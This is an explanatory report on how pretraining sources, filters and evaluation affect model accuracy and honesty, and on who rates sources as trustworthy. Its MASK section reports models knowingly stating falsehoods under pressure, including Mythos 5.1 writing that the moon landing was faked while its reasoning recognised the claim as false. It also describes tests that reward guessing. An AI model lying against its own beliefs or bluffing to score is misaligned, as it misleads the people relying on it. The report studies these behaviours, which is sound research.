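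Until about 2023, most developers believed that a capable model needed curated collections, such as books, technical papers and forum discussions, as well as web pages. The Pile, for example, combines 22 sources and takes only 18% of its text from the web. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, challenged this belief with a corpus made entirely of English pages from Common Crawl. They filtered pages with simple rules instead of a quality classifier, removed duplicates much more strictly than earlier developers had, and left out Wikipedia, which they meant to add separately. They then trained models of the same design on several corpora and averaged each model's scores on six tests of common sense, reading and school science.

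| Corpus | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 53.4% | 57.9% |
| C4 | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| RefinedWeb before filtering | 52.7% | 57.4% |
| RefinedWeb filtered, with duplicates | 54.3% | 58.2% |
| RefinedWeb, finished | 56.2% | 59.8% |

The comparison reflects both where each corpus's text came from and how well developers had prepared it. When Penedo and colleagues applied their own filtering rules and duplicate removal to the Pile, the smaller model's score rose to 55.2%, closing about two thirds of the gap. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports that the final mix for their Falcon models still included 16% curated text. None of the six tests in the comparison measures truthfulness.

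For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on corpora that differed in age, sources and filtering. Filtering for quality improved the models' answers to questions, even though it left less text. Filtering out toxic (rude or hateful) text made models less likely to write it, but also worse at recognising it and at answering questions on most subjects. Longpre and colleagues concluded that no single filter suits every purpose. Combining varied sources, such as books and web pages, generally helped. Training on old text hurt performance on newer material, and further training didn't fully fix this.

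### Corpora with documented origins

Two recent corpora show what developers give up when they admit only text whose origin they can document. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected English text from 30 sources that are out of copyright or openly licensed. People often republish other people's work under licences they have no right to grant, so the team rejected any source whose licence might not have come from the copyright holder. They manually checked the 1,000 websites that supplied the most web text, and picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels to transcribe.

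Developers can therefore investigate sources individually, at least for a small corpus. But these checks establish who owns a text, not whether it is accurate. The Common Pile's news sources include the fact-checking site Factly and Tasnim, an Iranian news agency close to the Revolutionary Guards. Its books from before 1929, like those in the best library of 1900, contain claims that have since been shown to be wrong.

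Kandpal and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, both called Comma, and compared them with models of similar size on 11 tests. In HellaSwag, one of them, the model picks the sentence that best continues a description of an everyday activity. Two others test coding, so the table also gives an average that excludes them.

| Model | Training tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average of all 11 | Average without coding |
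|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 1 trillion | 42.4 | 62.6 | 54.7 | 58.9 |
| LLaMA | 1 trillion | 34.8 | 76.2 | 53.4 | 59.9 |
| OpenLLaMA | 1 trillion | 40.3 | 72.6 | 54.5 | 59.8 |
| Comma | 2 trillion | 49.8 | 64.4 | 57.4 | 60.6 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 45.8 | 76.2 | 55.8 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeekLLM | 2 trillion | 48.5 | 74.1 | 58.8 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 77.0 | 77.0 | 71.3 | 69.1 |

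With the same amount of training, Comma did better than every rival except StableLM (45.2, not shown here) on MMLU's exam questions, but much worse than all of them on HellaSwag, which tests knowledge of everyday activities. Kandpal and colleagues cite research showing that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on personal blogs, tutorials, and text about hobbies and sports, which are scarce in the Common Pile. In a more controlled comparison, they trained identical small models on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora. The Common Pile model averaged 40.8%, compared with 39.6% for the Pile and 43.7% for FineWeb, the web corpus from which FineWeb-Edu comes.

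Quantity is a larger problem. The filtered Common Pile has roughly 460 billion tokens, so the team repeated many sources six times to reach a trillion, and some up to 16 times to reach two trillion. Qwen3's developers trained it on nearly 80 times as many tokens as the filtered corpus contains.

Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2026) assembled *Common Corpus*, which contains about two trillion tokens in many languages. Most of it comes with a web address and a licence, which a developer could turn into source labels. Their larger model did well on a test of grammar but less well on choosing the right ending for a story or identifying a cause or effect. Each test question has two options, so guessing would score about 50%.

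| Model | Grammar | Story endings | Cause and effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus model, 1.2 billion parameters | 79.7% | 52.6% | 54.1% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 79.9% | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| XGLM, 1.7 billion | 71.0% | 56.9% | 57.4% |
| OLMo, 1 billion | 69.9% | 51.7% | 51.8% |

Langlais and colleagues say their Common Corpus is large enough only for small models. Developers also disagree about what counts as good documentation. Kandpal and colleagues rejected OpenAlex, a catalogue of scientific papers, because its licence information is unreliable, while Common Corpus relies on it. Neither team tested truthfulness, so their results help show the drawbacks of choosing text by its origin but not the benefits.

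### When unfiltered text wins

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, argue that a developer with enough computing power should not filter at all. They applied five filters separately to a random sample of 670 million tokens from a collection of Common Crawl text.

| Filter | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with at least two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
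| Pages without too much repetition | 45.3% | 304 million |
| Pages in English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb's rules | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM's full pipeline, with a quality classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

They then trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version, repeating the text for longer and longer. For each dataset D they looked for the best result at any cost,

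L*(D) = min L(D, M, N)

where M is the number of parameters, N is the number of training steps and L is the model's average prediction error. They measured the error on C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of AI-written texts, all much cleaner than a raw crawl, so the test should if anything have favoured the filters.

The smallest model did better with most of the filters than with unfiltered text, and more training seemed unlikely to change that. But for models of 330 million parameters and above, the unfiltered text beat all five filtered versions after enough training, and this happened sooner for larger models.

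A carefully chosen web page can still teach a model more than a raw one. But the filtered datasets were small, so the models trained on the same text many times and gained less from each pass. Eventually, a poor page that is new to the model helps more than another pass over a good one. To test whether size alone explained the strictest filter's worse results, Mohri and colleagues increased its dataset from 14 million to 100 million tokens. The unfiltered sample still gave better results with a large enough model and enough training.

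Even deliberate junk did little lasting harm. Adding documents made of random letters, or real web pages with their words shuffled, hurt small models, but the effect shrank as models grew. At 330 million parameters, adding up to several times as much shuffled text as real text eventually improved predictions. Shuffling "The capital of France is Paris" still leaves "France" and "Paris" together, so a model can learn that they are connected.

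To estimate what would happen with a full crawl, the researchers repeated the comparison with RefinedWeb's rules on samples of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters. Larger samples needed disproportionately more training before unfiltered text produced the better model. The researchers extended this trend to the whole collection of 240 trillion tokens, which is 24,000 times larger than any sample they tested. They predict that not filtering becomes the better choice at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030. Under one of their two methods, which assumes four passes through the text, the prediction implies a model with well over 100 trillion parameters. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important until developers have computing power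 on that scale.

### Why falsehoods differ from noise

Mohri and colleagues warn that their result may not apply to false statements. They expect that a model will learn the wrong capital if it is trained on "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough. A random string doesn't have this effect because nobody asks a question that resembles it.

They support the distinction with a simplified mathematical model that predicts several kinds of text at once. If it has room for r separate patterns, its lowest possible error is

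Σ σⱼ² (summed over j > r) + unavoidable noise

where σⱼ measures the importance of the j-th pattern, starting with the most important. Once r is large enough to include every pattern, the first term disappears and bad text no longer interferes with good. But the proof assumes that the input always shows which kind of text the model is reading. This is true of shuffled words, but not of a false article written like a textbook.

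The researchers argue that harmful text of this kind is rare in Common Crawl. For each question in four MMLU subjects, they searched the crawl for pages containing the question's keywords. They had GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, judge whether each page supported the correct answer. The table shows the average number of pages in each category.

| Subject | Support the answer | Refute it | Related, but neither | Unrelated |
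|---|---|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 13.22 | 7.50 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 10.14 | 17.41 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 11.07 | 13.40 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 14.30 | 11.23 |

Supporting pages outnumber refuting ones by at least twelve to one, but this is an easy test because the exam subjects are settled. Few people have a motive to lie about genetics, and those who use its rare technical terms have usually studied it. A fairer test would count pages for and against wartime claims, corporate talking points and the misconceptions in TruthfulQA.

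The training experiment also avoids the danger of coordinated repetition because, as the researchers acknowledge, a small random sample contains far fewer duplicates than the whole crawl. If 150 websites carry the same false story, a sample of one token in 360,000 will probably contain none of the copies, while the full crawl could contain all of them.

### When filtering makes answers more accurate

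An appendix by Mohri and colleagues gives a condition for when a filter helps. It assumes that a model answers a question according to the share of similar training examples that give each answer. Let p be the share that give the correct answer, a the fraction of correct examples that the filter keeps, and b the fraction of false ones that it keeps. After filtering, the correct share is

p / (p + (1 − p) × b/a)

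and the improvement, measured as the fall in the model's prediction error for the correct answer, is

−log(p + (1 − p) × b/a)

If any of the examples are false, filtering helps only when it keeps a larger fraction of the correct examples than of the false ones (b/a < 1). Some invented filters illustrate this for the knuckle-cracking myth, where 30% of documents are correct, and for a settled subject, where 93% are.

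| Filter | Correct before | Correct documents kept | False documents kept | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores accuracy | 30% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Prefers polished myths | 30% | 20% | 40% | 18% |
| Judges sources well | 30% | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| Judges sources well, settled subject | 93% | 80% | 20% | 98% |

GPT-3's quality filter probably belongs in the first row, since it scored reliable and unreliable news outlets about the same. The formula therefore supports selecting text by source when the subject is disputed and someone can assess the sources well. On settled subjects, even a good filter can improve the text only a little.

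The formula also shows how a strict filter can fail. If it removes 99% of a corpus, it may remove every page that correctly answers a particular question, since some facts appear only once. The fraction a then falls to zero, and the model does worse on that question even if the remaining sources are reliable.

### Whether a model needs bad text to recognise it

One argument for keeping bad text is that a model must be trained on it to recognise and avoid it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with toxic text in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of 4chan posts, which made up between 0% and 25% of the corpus. They then tried several ways of making the trained models less toxic. One was steering, which finds a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and shifts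 the activity the opposite way as the model generates text.

| Toxicity of output (0 to 100) | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Further training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Further training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

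The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic at first than the model trained without it, but less toxic after every correction. Strong steering also made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Steering worked best when 4chan made up about 10% of the training text.

Li and colleagues explain the result by how cleanly a model separates one concept from others. If vᵢ is a direction of length 1 that represents concept i, they define its entanglement as

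Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

An entanglement value near 1 means that one concept's direction almost coincides with another's, so changing one also changes the other. In a very small artificial model, entanglement fell as the researchers added examples of a rare concept. In the larger models, they could detect toxicity more accurately from internal activity when the models had been trained on 4chan text.

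This may carry over to falsehoods that have a recognisable sign. Researchers first developed steering to reduce false answers, and Joshi and colleagues could recover both the true and the false answer from a model whose corpus included a consistently truthful group. But toxicity is usually visible in the wording, while the wrong capital city reads no differently from the right one. Suppressing a false answer also helps only if the model has learned the true one, whereas a sentence without its insult is already acceptable. False documents also change which claims a model treats as true, as the bushfire experiment and others showed. Li and colleagues tested only toxicity and left other features to future work.

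The argument supports keeping documents about falsehoods more strongly than it supports keeping large numbers of false documents. A page that quotes the Donation of Constantine and explains Valla's objections shows a model what the forgery claimed and gives it a competing account, while thousands of pages that present the decree as genuine show only what it claimed.

### People, languages and places that filters remove

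Filters can also remove text about some groups more than others. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven filters on five samples of English Common Crawl pages, each with about 103,000 documents. They identified the people named in the pages, looked up each person's gender and origin in a public database, and counted how many mentions each filter removed. Their "post-colonial" category includes people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. The table shows five of the filters.

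| Share of mentions removed | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's list of "bad words" | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hate-speech word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

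All five filters aimed at harmful language, including two not shown here, removed mentions of women most often. The losses were small, and the filters' developers intended some of them, since the most common occupation among the Western women removed was pornographic actor. The two quality filters removed far more text and affected men more. They were also poor at removing harmful language, and the one based on Wikipedia kept more than 90% of the sentences that the other filters had flagged.

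The study counts people well known enough to appear in a database, not the people who wrote the pages, so it can't show how many ordinary people's accounts filtering removes. Indirect evidence suggests it removes many. Penedo and colleagues found that common blocklists wrongly included popular blogging platforms and that word filters could easily block medical and legal pages. GPT-3's filter also gave lower scores to writing in the first person, which is how most eyewitnesses write.

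Languages other than English lose even more. An English-only rule removed nearly 72% of the tokens in the sample used by Mohri and colleagues. Even in Common Corpus, one of the most varied open collections, only nine languages have at least 10 billion tokens. In a language where state media supply much of the web text, a filter that removes personal blogs may leave no alternative to the state's account.

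Filtering out a local account can also remove corroboration. Suppose an army captures a town and a respected national newspaper repeats the army's announcement. A resident who watched from a cellar describes the capture on a blog that nobody has rated. A strict source filter keeps the newspaper report and drops the blog, leaving the corpus without an independent witness to the capture.

### Blocking bad sources or admitting only good ones

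The coverage a developer loses depends largely on how the filter treats unrated sources. Suppose each of NewsGuard's roughly 35,000 rated sources is one of the 40.2 million hosts in the August 2026 crawl, and 40% of them fail. Blocking only the sources that fail removes 14,000 hosts, or 0.03% of the total. Admitting only the sources that pass keeps 21,000 hosts and removes more than 99.9%. The difference would be smaller if measured in pages, because news sites are large, but the second policy would still discard most of the web.

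Blocking known offenders therefore sacrifices little capability or coverage, but it misses any unreliable site that nobody has rated yet, such as a new think tank that publishes a hundred reports in nine days. A developer could keep unrated sites but limit that risk by capping how much text comes from any one publisher. Such a cap would easily allow the resident's single blog post but exclude most of the think tank's half a million words.

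## Why accurate sources do not by themselves make an honest model

Even if every statement in a corpus were true, a model trained on it could still give false answers. It would have no myths to imitate, but it might guess at facts the corpus doesn't contain or, if someone asked it to, contradict facts it had learned.

### Guessing a birthday

In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, for the computer scientist Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in autumn. "Why Language Models Hallucinate", an OpenAI paper by Kalai and three colleagues, explains such plausible falsehoods, which are called hallucinations. Their proof assumes that the training text has no errors. They expect real text, which has many, to produce even more false answers.

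The proof compares writing a statement with an easier task, judging whether a statement is valid:

1. Build a test in which half the statements are true ones, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half are plausible false ones picked at random.
2. Use the language model as the judge. If there are |E| possible false statements, it accepts any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E| and rejects the rest.
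3. Let m be the fraction of the test that it misjudges.

When the same model writes statements of its own, the fraction that are false is at least

2m − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the gap between the share of training text that the model scores above the threshold and the share of its own output that it scores above it. A model that cannot tell a person's birthday from the 364 wrong dates will misjudge nearly half the test, so nearly all the birthdays it writes will be false.

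Pretraining tends to keep δ small because it trains the model to predict the training text better. If the model gave too much or too little probability to everything above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down or up would improve its predictions.

### Facts that appear only once

A developer can estimate a model's error rate on birthdays by counting the birthdays that appear only once in the corpus. Kalai and Santosh Vempala introduced this method in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), based on an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday statements in a corpus are about people whose birthdays appear nowhere else in it, then roughly 20% of any further birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays the corpus lacks. The model's errors are mainly about these missing people. Counting the birthdays that appear once is only a way to estimate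 how many are missing.

Let N be the number of birthday statements in the training text and s the share that are a person's only one. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is at least

s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Suppose a corpus has 100 million birthday statements and s is 20%. The second term is 0.5% and the third, an allowance for chance, is 1.5%. Subtracting both from s leaves 18%, so a perfectly calibrated model would give a false birthday at least 18% of the time. The OpenAI team also proves that some calibrated algorithm would keep its error rate to about 20%, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum.

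The result depends on several conditions:

- Every statement in the training text is true.
- Each fact is arbitrary, so the model cannot work it out from other facts. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of the year *The Shining* came out. The answer to a sum is different, because it follows from rules.
- People ask about each fact as often as it comes up in the training text.
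- There is only one way to write each fact. The researchers expect more errors if there are several.
- The model is well calibrated, as base models often are.

The last condition means that hallucination is not inevitable for every AI system. A program with a database and a calculator would never hallucinate if it answered only the questions they cover and replied "I don't know" to everything else, but it would predict ordinary text very poorly. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns reduced hallucination in a controlled setting by making a model less calibrated, so that it favoured facts it had learned well.

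*Innovation* (2026) notes that the original version of Kalai and Vempala's theory has no notion of truth apart from the training documents. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The original also covered only text written without a prompt. The 2025 version adds prompts and "I don't know" answers, but it still assumes that the training text is true, so it describes the errors that remain after perfect source selection and cannot show how many errors selection would prevent.

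Perfectly accurate text also cannot help a model with a task it is unable to do. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds. It processes the word as four tokens (D, EEP, SEE and K) rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, correctly counts one.

### How a filter can increase guessing

The OpenAI team draws no conclusions about filtering, but its bound implies that strict selection can have a downside even when it keeps only true statements. A filter may reduce a fact's mentions from two to one, or remove its only mention.

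Suppose a corpus correctly gives the birthdays of 1,000 people, and a filter keeps a random half of the mentions. The average result is as follows.

| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| People never mentioned | 0 | 210 |
| People mentioned once | 200 | 380 |
| People mentioned twice | 320 | 260 |
| People mentioned three times | 0 | 120 |
| People mentioned four times | 480 | 30 |
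| Total mentions | 2,760 | 1,380 |
| Share of mentions that are a person's only one | 7% | 28% |

The filter halves the text but almost quadruples the share of facts that appear only once. The theorem gives no useful bound for a corpus this small, because the allowance for chance would exceed 100%. In a corpus with the same proportions and 100,000 times as many people, the filter would raise the minimum error rate for a calibrated model from about 6% to about 26%.

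Real source filters don't remove text at random. One that favours well-known publishers will probably keep several mentions of Einstein's birthday and remove the local obituary that gives a schoolteacher's. The share of people mentioned only once can also mislead a developer. A filter that removed the 200 people mentioned once would reduce that share to zero, but the model would learn fewer facts and users could still ask about those people. Developers should therefore test filters on a fixed set of questions chosen before filtering.

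The harm from removing mentions also depends on whether they were true. If half of them gave the wrong date, removing them might do more good than harm. One compromise would be to keep a page from an unrated site when it agrees with a trusted source. Such a page may be a copy, so it wouldn't corroborate the fact, but it can still help the model remember it. Training several times on the trusted page could have the same effect, though neither method would restore the 210 missing birthdays.

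### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training can teach a model to say when it doesn't know a fact. The OpenAI team argues that the usual tests discourage this, because most give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while a model that says "I don't know" has no chance. Of ten popular tests the team examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth might give less credit for it than for a fair answer containing a falsehood. If the team is right, developers who train models to do well on such tests will train them to guess.

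The team's remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with a probability p of being right can then expect a score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model that is 60% sure should expect to lose three points by answering, so it does better to say that it doesn't know.

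The argument is sound as arithmetic, but the team didn't train models under different scoring rules to see how much the models' guessing changed. Some developers also already report tests that penalise errors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, since replaced by version 5.2, includes a test of factual knowledge in 41 subjects without web access. The score is the number of correct answers minus wrong ones, divided by the total number of questions, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5.

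Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, about the same as its predecessor, Mythos 5. It answered "I don't know" less often and gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. Because the net score barely changed, about half of the additional answers must have been right. A one-point penalty for wrong answers doesn't discourage guesses that are right half the time, although a doctor or a patient might want a model to answer only when it is much more likely to be right.

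The OpenAI team acknowledges that sorting answers into correct, wrong and "I don't know" is crude, because some errors are worse than others and a model can also hedge or ask a question. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. When a search finds nothing, a guess still scores better than "I don't know" under the usual scoring rules. Choosing better pretraining sources doesn't change that incentive either.

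### Measuring lies under pressure

A model can also know the right answer and give a wrong one. MASK, the test by Ren and colleagues, measures this kind of dishonesty. It has 1,500 examples, each based on a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate was above 5% in 2020. A test has three steps:

1. Give the model a prompt that creates pressure to state a falsehood, for example by asking for a press statement that would read better with a different figure.
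2. Ask about the same claim neutrally three times. For yes-or-no claims, also ask two related questions.
3. Have another language model work out which position each answer takes, then count a lie if the statement made under pressure contradicts the neutral answers.

An evasive answer doesn't count as a lie, and neither does any answer from a model whose neutral answers are inconsistent. The automated results matched human labels in 86.4% of a sample of 150. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had just lied, its replies matched the test's result 83.6% of the time.

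Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. In a group of 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). They conclude that high honesty scores probably come from design decisions and later training rather than from abilities acquired in pretraining.

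Part of the negative correlation could be a side effect of the scoring, because a model without a consistent belief cannot lie. If two models each lie in 40% of the cases where they have a belief, but one has beliefs in 60% of cases and the other in 90%, their honesty scores will be 76% and 64%. Larger models do give consistent answers more often. Responding to a similar concern in an online discussion of the paper, Ren and colleagues said that leaving out the cases without a belief gave similar results.

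The rule also means that MASK doesn't count guesses as lies. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays would show that it had no belief about the date, but each confident answer was still dishonest in the strict sense, because the model didn't believe it. A high MASK score therefore shows that a model seldom contradicts itself under pressure, but not that it admits what it doesn't know.

### Newer models and the moon landing

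Some newer models do much better. The top scores on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, are about 96%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95% when allowed to reason before answering, while GPT-4o scored 60% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 49%. These scores count evasive answers and missing beliefs as honest, and these make up roughly 25% to 35% of all cases.

Honesty hasn't improved steadily, even within one company. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results, gives scores of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic later found Mythos 5.1 less honest on MASK than the other Claude models it had released since Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 was more willing to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids when a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions) called for it. In its written reasoning, the model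 recognised that these claims were false, but it wrote them anyway, partly because it judged them "low-harm".

Better sources on the moon landing would not have prevented those answers, because the model already had the facts. Changes after pretraining can improve honesty. When Ren and colleagues prompted Llama-2-7B, a small older model, to be honest, its honesty score rose by 12.2%. Adjusting the internal activity of Llama-2-13B raised its score by 13.1%. Both models still lied in many cases.

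### What source selection can reach

| Why the answer is false | What choosing sources can do | What else can help |
|---|---|---|
| The training text repeats a falsehood | Remove the falsehood or reduce its share | Post-training, which already corrects some common misconceptions |
| The training text lacks the fact | Keep accurate pages on obscure subjects | Training the model to admit ignorance; web search |
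| The model cannot do the task | Little | A better model, or reasoning before answering |
| The model contradicts what it believes | Little, on present evidence | Post-training and the developer's instructions |

Source selection therefore mainly affects accuracy, and little evidence supports the premise that more truthful sources also make a model more honest. The evidence against it is indirect, because the models tested on MASK differed in much more than their training text. Pretraining text might still affect honesty by showing how people behave when they don't know something. In the bound for birthdays, N includes admissions of ignorance, so a corpus with more of them has a lower share of facts seen once, and a calibrated model trained on it would guess less. Selecting for authority could reduce the number of such admissions if reference books omit what their authors don't know, while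 people on forums say they aren't sure.

Developers could test whether more reliable sources make a model more honest by pretraining one model on text from more reliable sources and another on text from less reliable ones, giving both the same post-training, and comparing their scores on MASK. They would need to report accuracy, lies and missing beliefs separately, because better sources might give a model more consistent beliefs, and so more opportunities to contradict them, even if its tendency to lie stayed the same.

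## Who decides what counts as trustworthy

Before a developer can train one model on reliable sources and another on unreliable ones, someone has to decide which are which. Developers, volunteers, rating companies and governments already make these judgements. Website owners can sometimes object, but often they never learn how their site was judged.

### Developers and their prompts

Developers make most of the decisions, usually in private. They choose which collections to gather, write the filtering rules and set the thresholds. *Invisible Source Skew* (DiResta and Klonick, 2026) points out that AI companies have a second channel, the search results that a model consults as it answers. Paywalls and restrictions on crawlers also limit what reaches a model. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) found that within about a year, websites had blocked AI crawlers from more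 than 28% of the text from C4's most actively maintained sources. Some careful publishers may therefore be missing before any filter runs.

With a graded filter, much depends on one short prompt, such as FineWeb-Edu's prompt about usefulness in school. Because FineWeb-Edu's developers published their work, other researchers could show that changing only a page's style raises its score. Outsiders can't run that test on a company's secret filter. The owner of a discarded page has no one to appeal to in either case.

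*Where Truth Lies* (Chua, 2026) discusses a *Washington Post* finding that chatbots searching the web to answer questions about the US midterm elections relied on The Ballot Brief, an obscure site run by one person, and repeated some of its errors. Chua thinks they favoured the site because its pages were easy for machines to read. ChatGPT cited it far less after the newspaper raised the issue, and Microsoft's Copilot did the same once the story appeared, but Anthropic's citations of it increased. Companies can change search results quickly, but a mistake in choosing pretraining text lasts as long as the model does.

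### Reddit users

OpenAI let Reddit users choose the sources for GPT-2, its 2019 model. It collected web pages linked from posts with at least three "karma", roughly upvotes minus downvotes, starting with 45 million links and ending with about 8 million documents. OpenAI took the score as a sign that other users had found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny", and didn't present it as a test of truth.

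The voters did not know that they were choosing training text, and they were an unusual group. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were under 30. A publisher could not appeal if voters ignored its pages, though anyone with a few spare accounts could supply the three votes required. The method also let in sources that other groups had rejected. The *Daily Mail* was among the ten largest sources in OpenWebText, a public recreation of OpenAI's collection, although Wikipedia's editors had decided in 2017 that the newspaper was generally unreliable and should seldom be cited.

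### Wikipedia's editors

English Wikipedia's volunteer editors use a much more open procedure. They keep a public list of several hundred sources they have repeatedly debated and place each in one of five categories: generally reliable, no consensus, generally unreliable, deprecated or blacklisted. Any editor can challenge a listing on a public noticeboard. When a formal debate ends, usually after about a month, someone who took no part in it weighs the arguments, rather than counting votes, to decide what the participants agreed.

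In April 2024 the editors began to debate whether the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, was a reliable source. They considered separately its coverage of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, its coverage of antisemitism and its database of hate symbols. Critics argued that the ADL campaigned for Israel and treated criticism of Israel as antisemitism. Defenders replied that an organisation can have strong opinions and still report facts accurately.

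That June, the editors who closed the debate found a consensus that the ADL was generally unreliable on the conflict, including where it overlaps with antisemitism. They judged it broadly reliable on other aspects of antisemitism and on basic facts about hate symbols. The ADL called the decision part of a campaign to delegitimise it. More than 40 Jewish organisations asked the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, to intervene. The foundation answered that it does not decide how editors classify sources, and the listing stood. The ADL's supporters could start another debate, but the same pool of volunteers would judge it.

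Anyone can read the Wikipedia editors' arguments on both sides, whereas most developers don't publish theirs. But the editors are mostly anonymous volunteers, so on a divisive subject the result may depend on which editors take part. They are also deciding what an encyclopedia should cite, while a developer might want the ADL's statements on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict as evidence of what the ADL believes.

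### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

NewsGuard rates the trustworthiness of news sites for paying customers. It publishes its nine criteria and asks a site for comment before criticising it. A publisher that still disagrees can complain or sue, and NewsGuard says outlets across the political spectrum have done so. Advertisers use the ratings to decide where their advertisements appear, so the ratings have commercial effects. If a developer used them to choose pretraining text, NewsGuard's judgments would also influence what models learn.

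The company's own dispute is with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, now the agency's chairman, accused NewsGuard of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* follows what happened next:

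- In May 2025 the FTC demanded records of NewsGuard's methods, journalistic materials and communications, and the identities of the outlets it had rated since 2018. NewsGuard produced more than 41,000 pages, but the agency's staff wanted more.
- The FTC also approved a merger of two advertising companies, Omnicom and Interpublic, on a condition that NewsGuard says effectively stops Omnicom from using its ratings.
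- In February 2026 NewsGuard sued, arguing that the agency was punishing it for its journalism.
- In April the FTC settled with three more advertising companies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. They may no longer direct advertisers' money according to views on the "veracity of news reporting" unless the advertiser explicitly asks. The FTC then dropped its demand for records, saying that the settlement had made it unnecessary.
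- A judge refused to block the FTC's actions while the case continued, because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed.

In early October 2026, appeals court judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about what harm the FTC had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The FTC denies that its demand was retaliation. The R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win* argues that it plainly was, and notes that another court granted an injunction against a similar FTC demand to the media watchdog Media Matters.

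The concern behind the FTC's case is real. If most advertising agencies rely on one company's list, a mistaken rating can cut off much of a site's income, and the publisher cannot replace the raters. But the FTC's settlement replaces the rating company's power with a government restriction on whether agencies may consider accuracy at all. The restriction covers advertising companies, so a model developer can still buy the ratings.

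### The volunteers of BigScience

BigScience, a project coordinated by the company Hugging Face, tried to involve more people in choosing sources. More than a thousand researchers took part, and in 2022 they released an open model called BLOOM. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2022) describes how they assembled its training text. People who spoke each language proposed and documented sources, partly at events run with groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages. These sources supplied 62% of the text. The rest came from a filtered web crawl, and fluent speakers helped set the filters for their languages.

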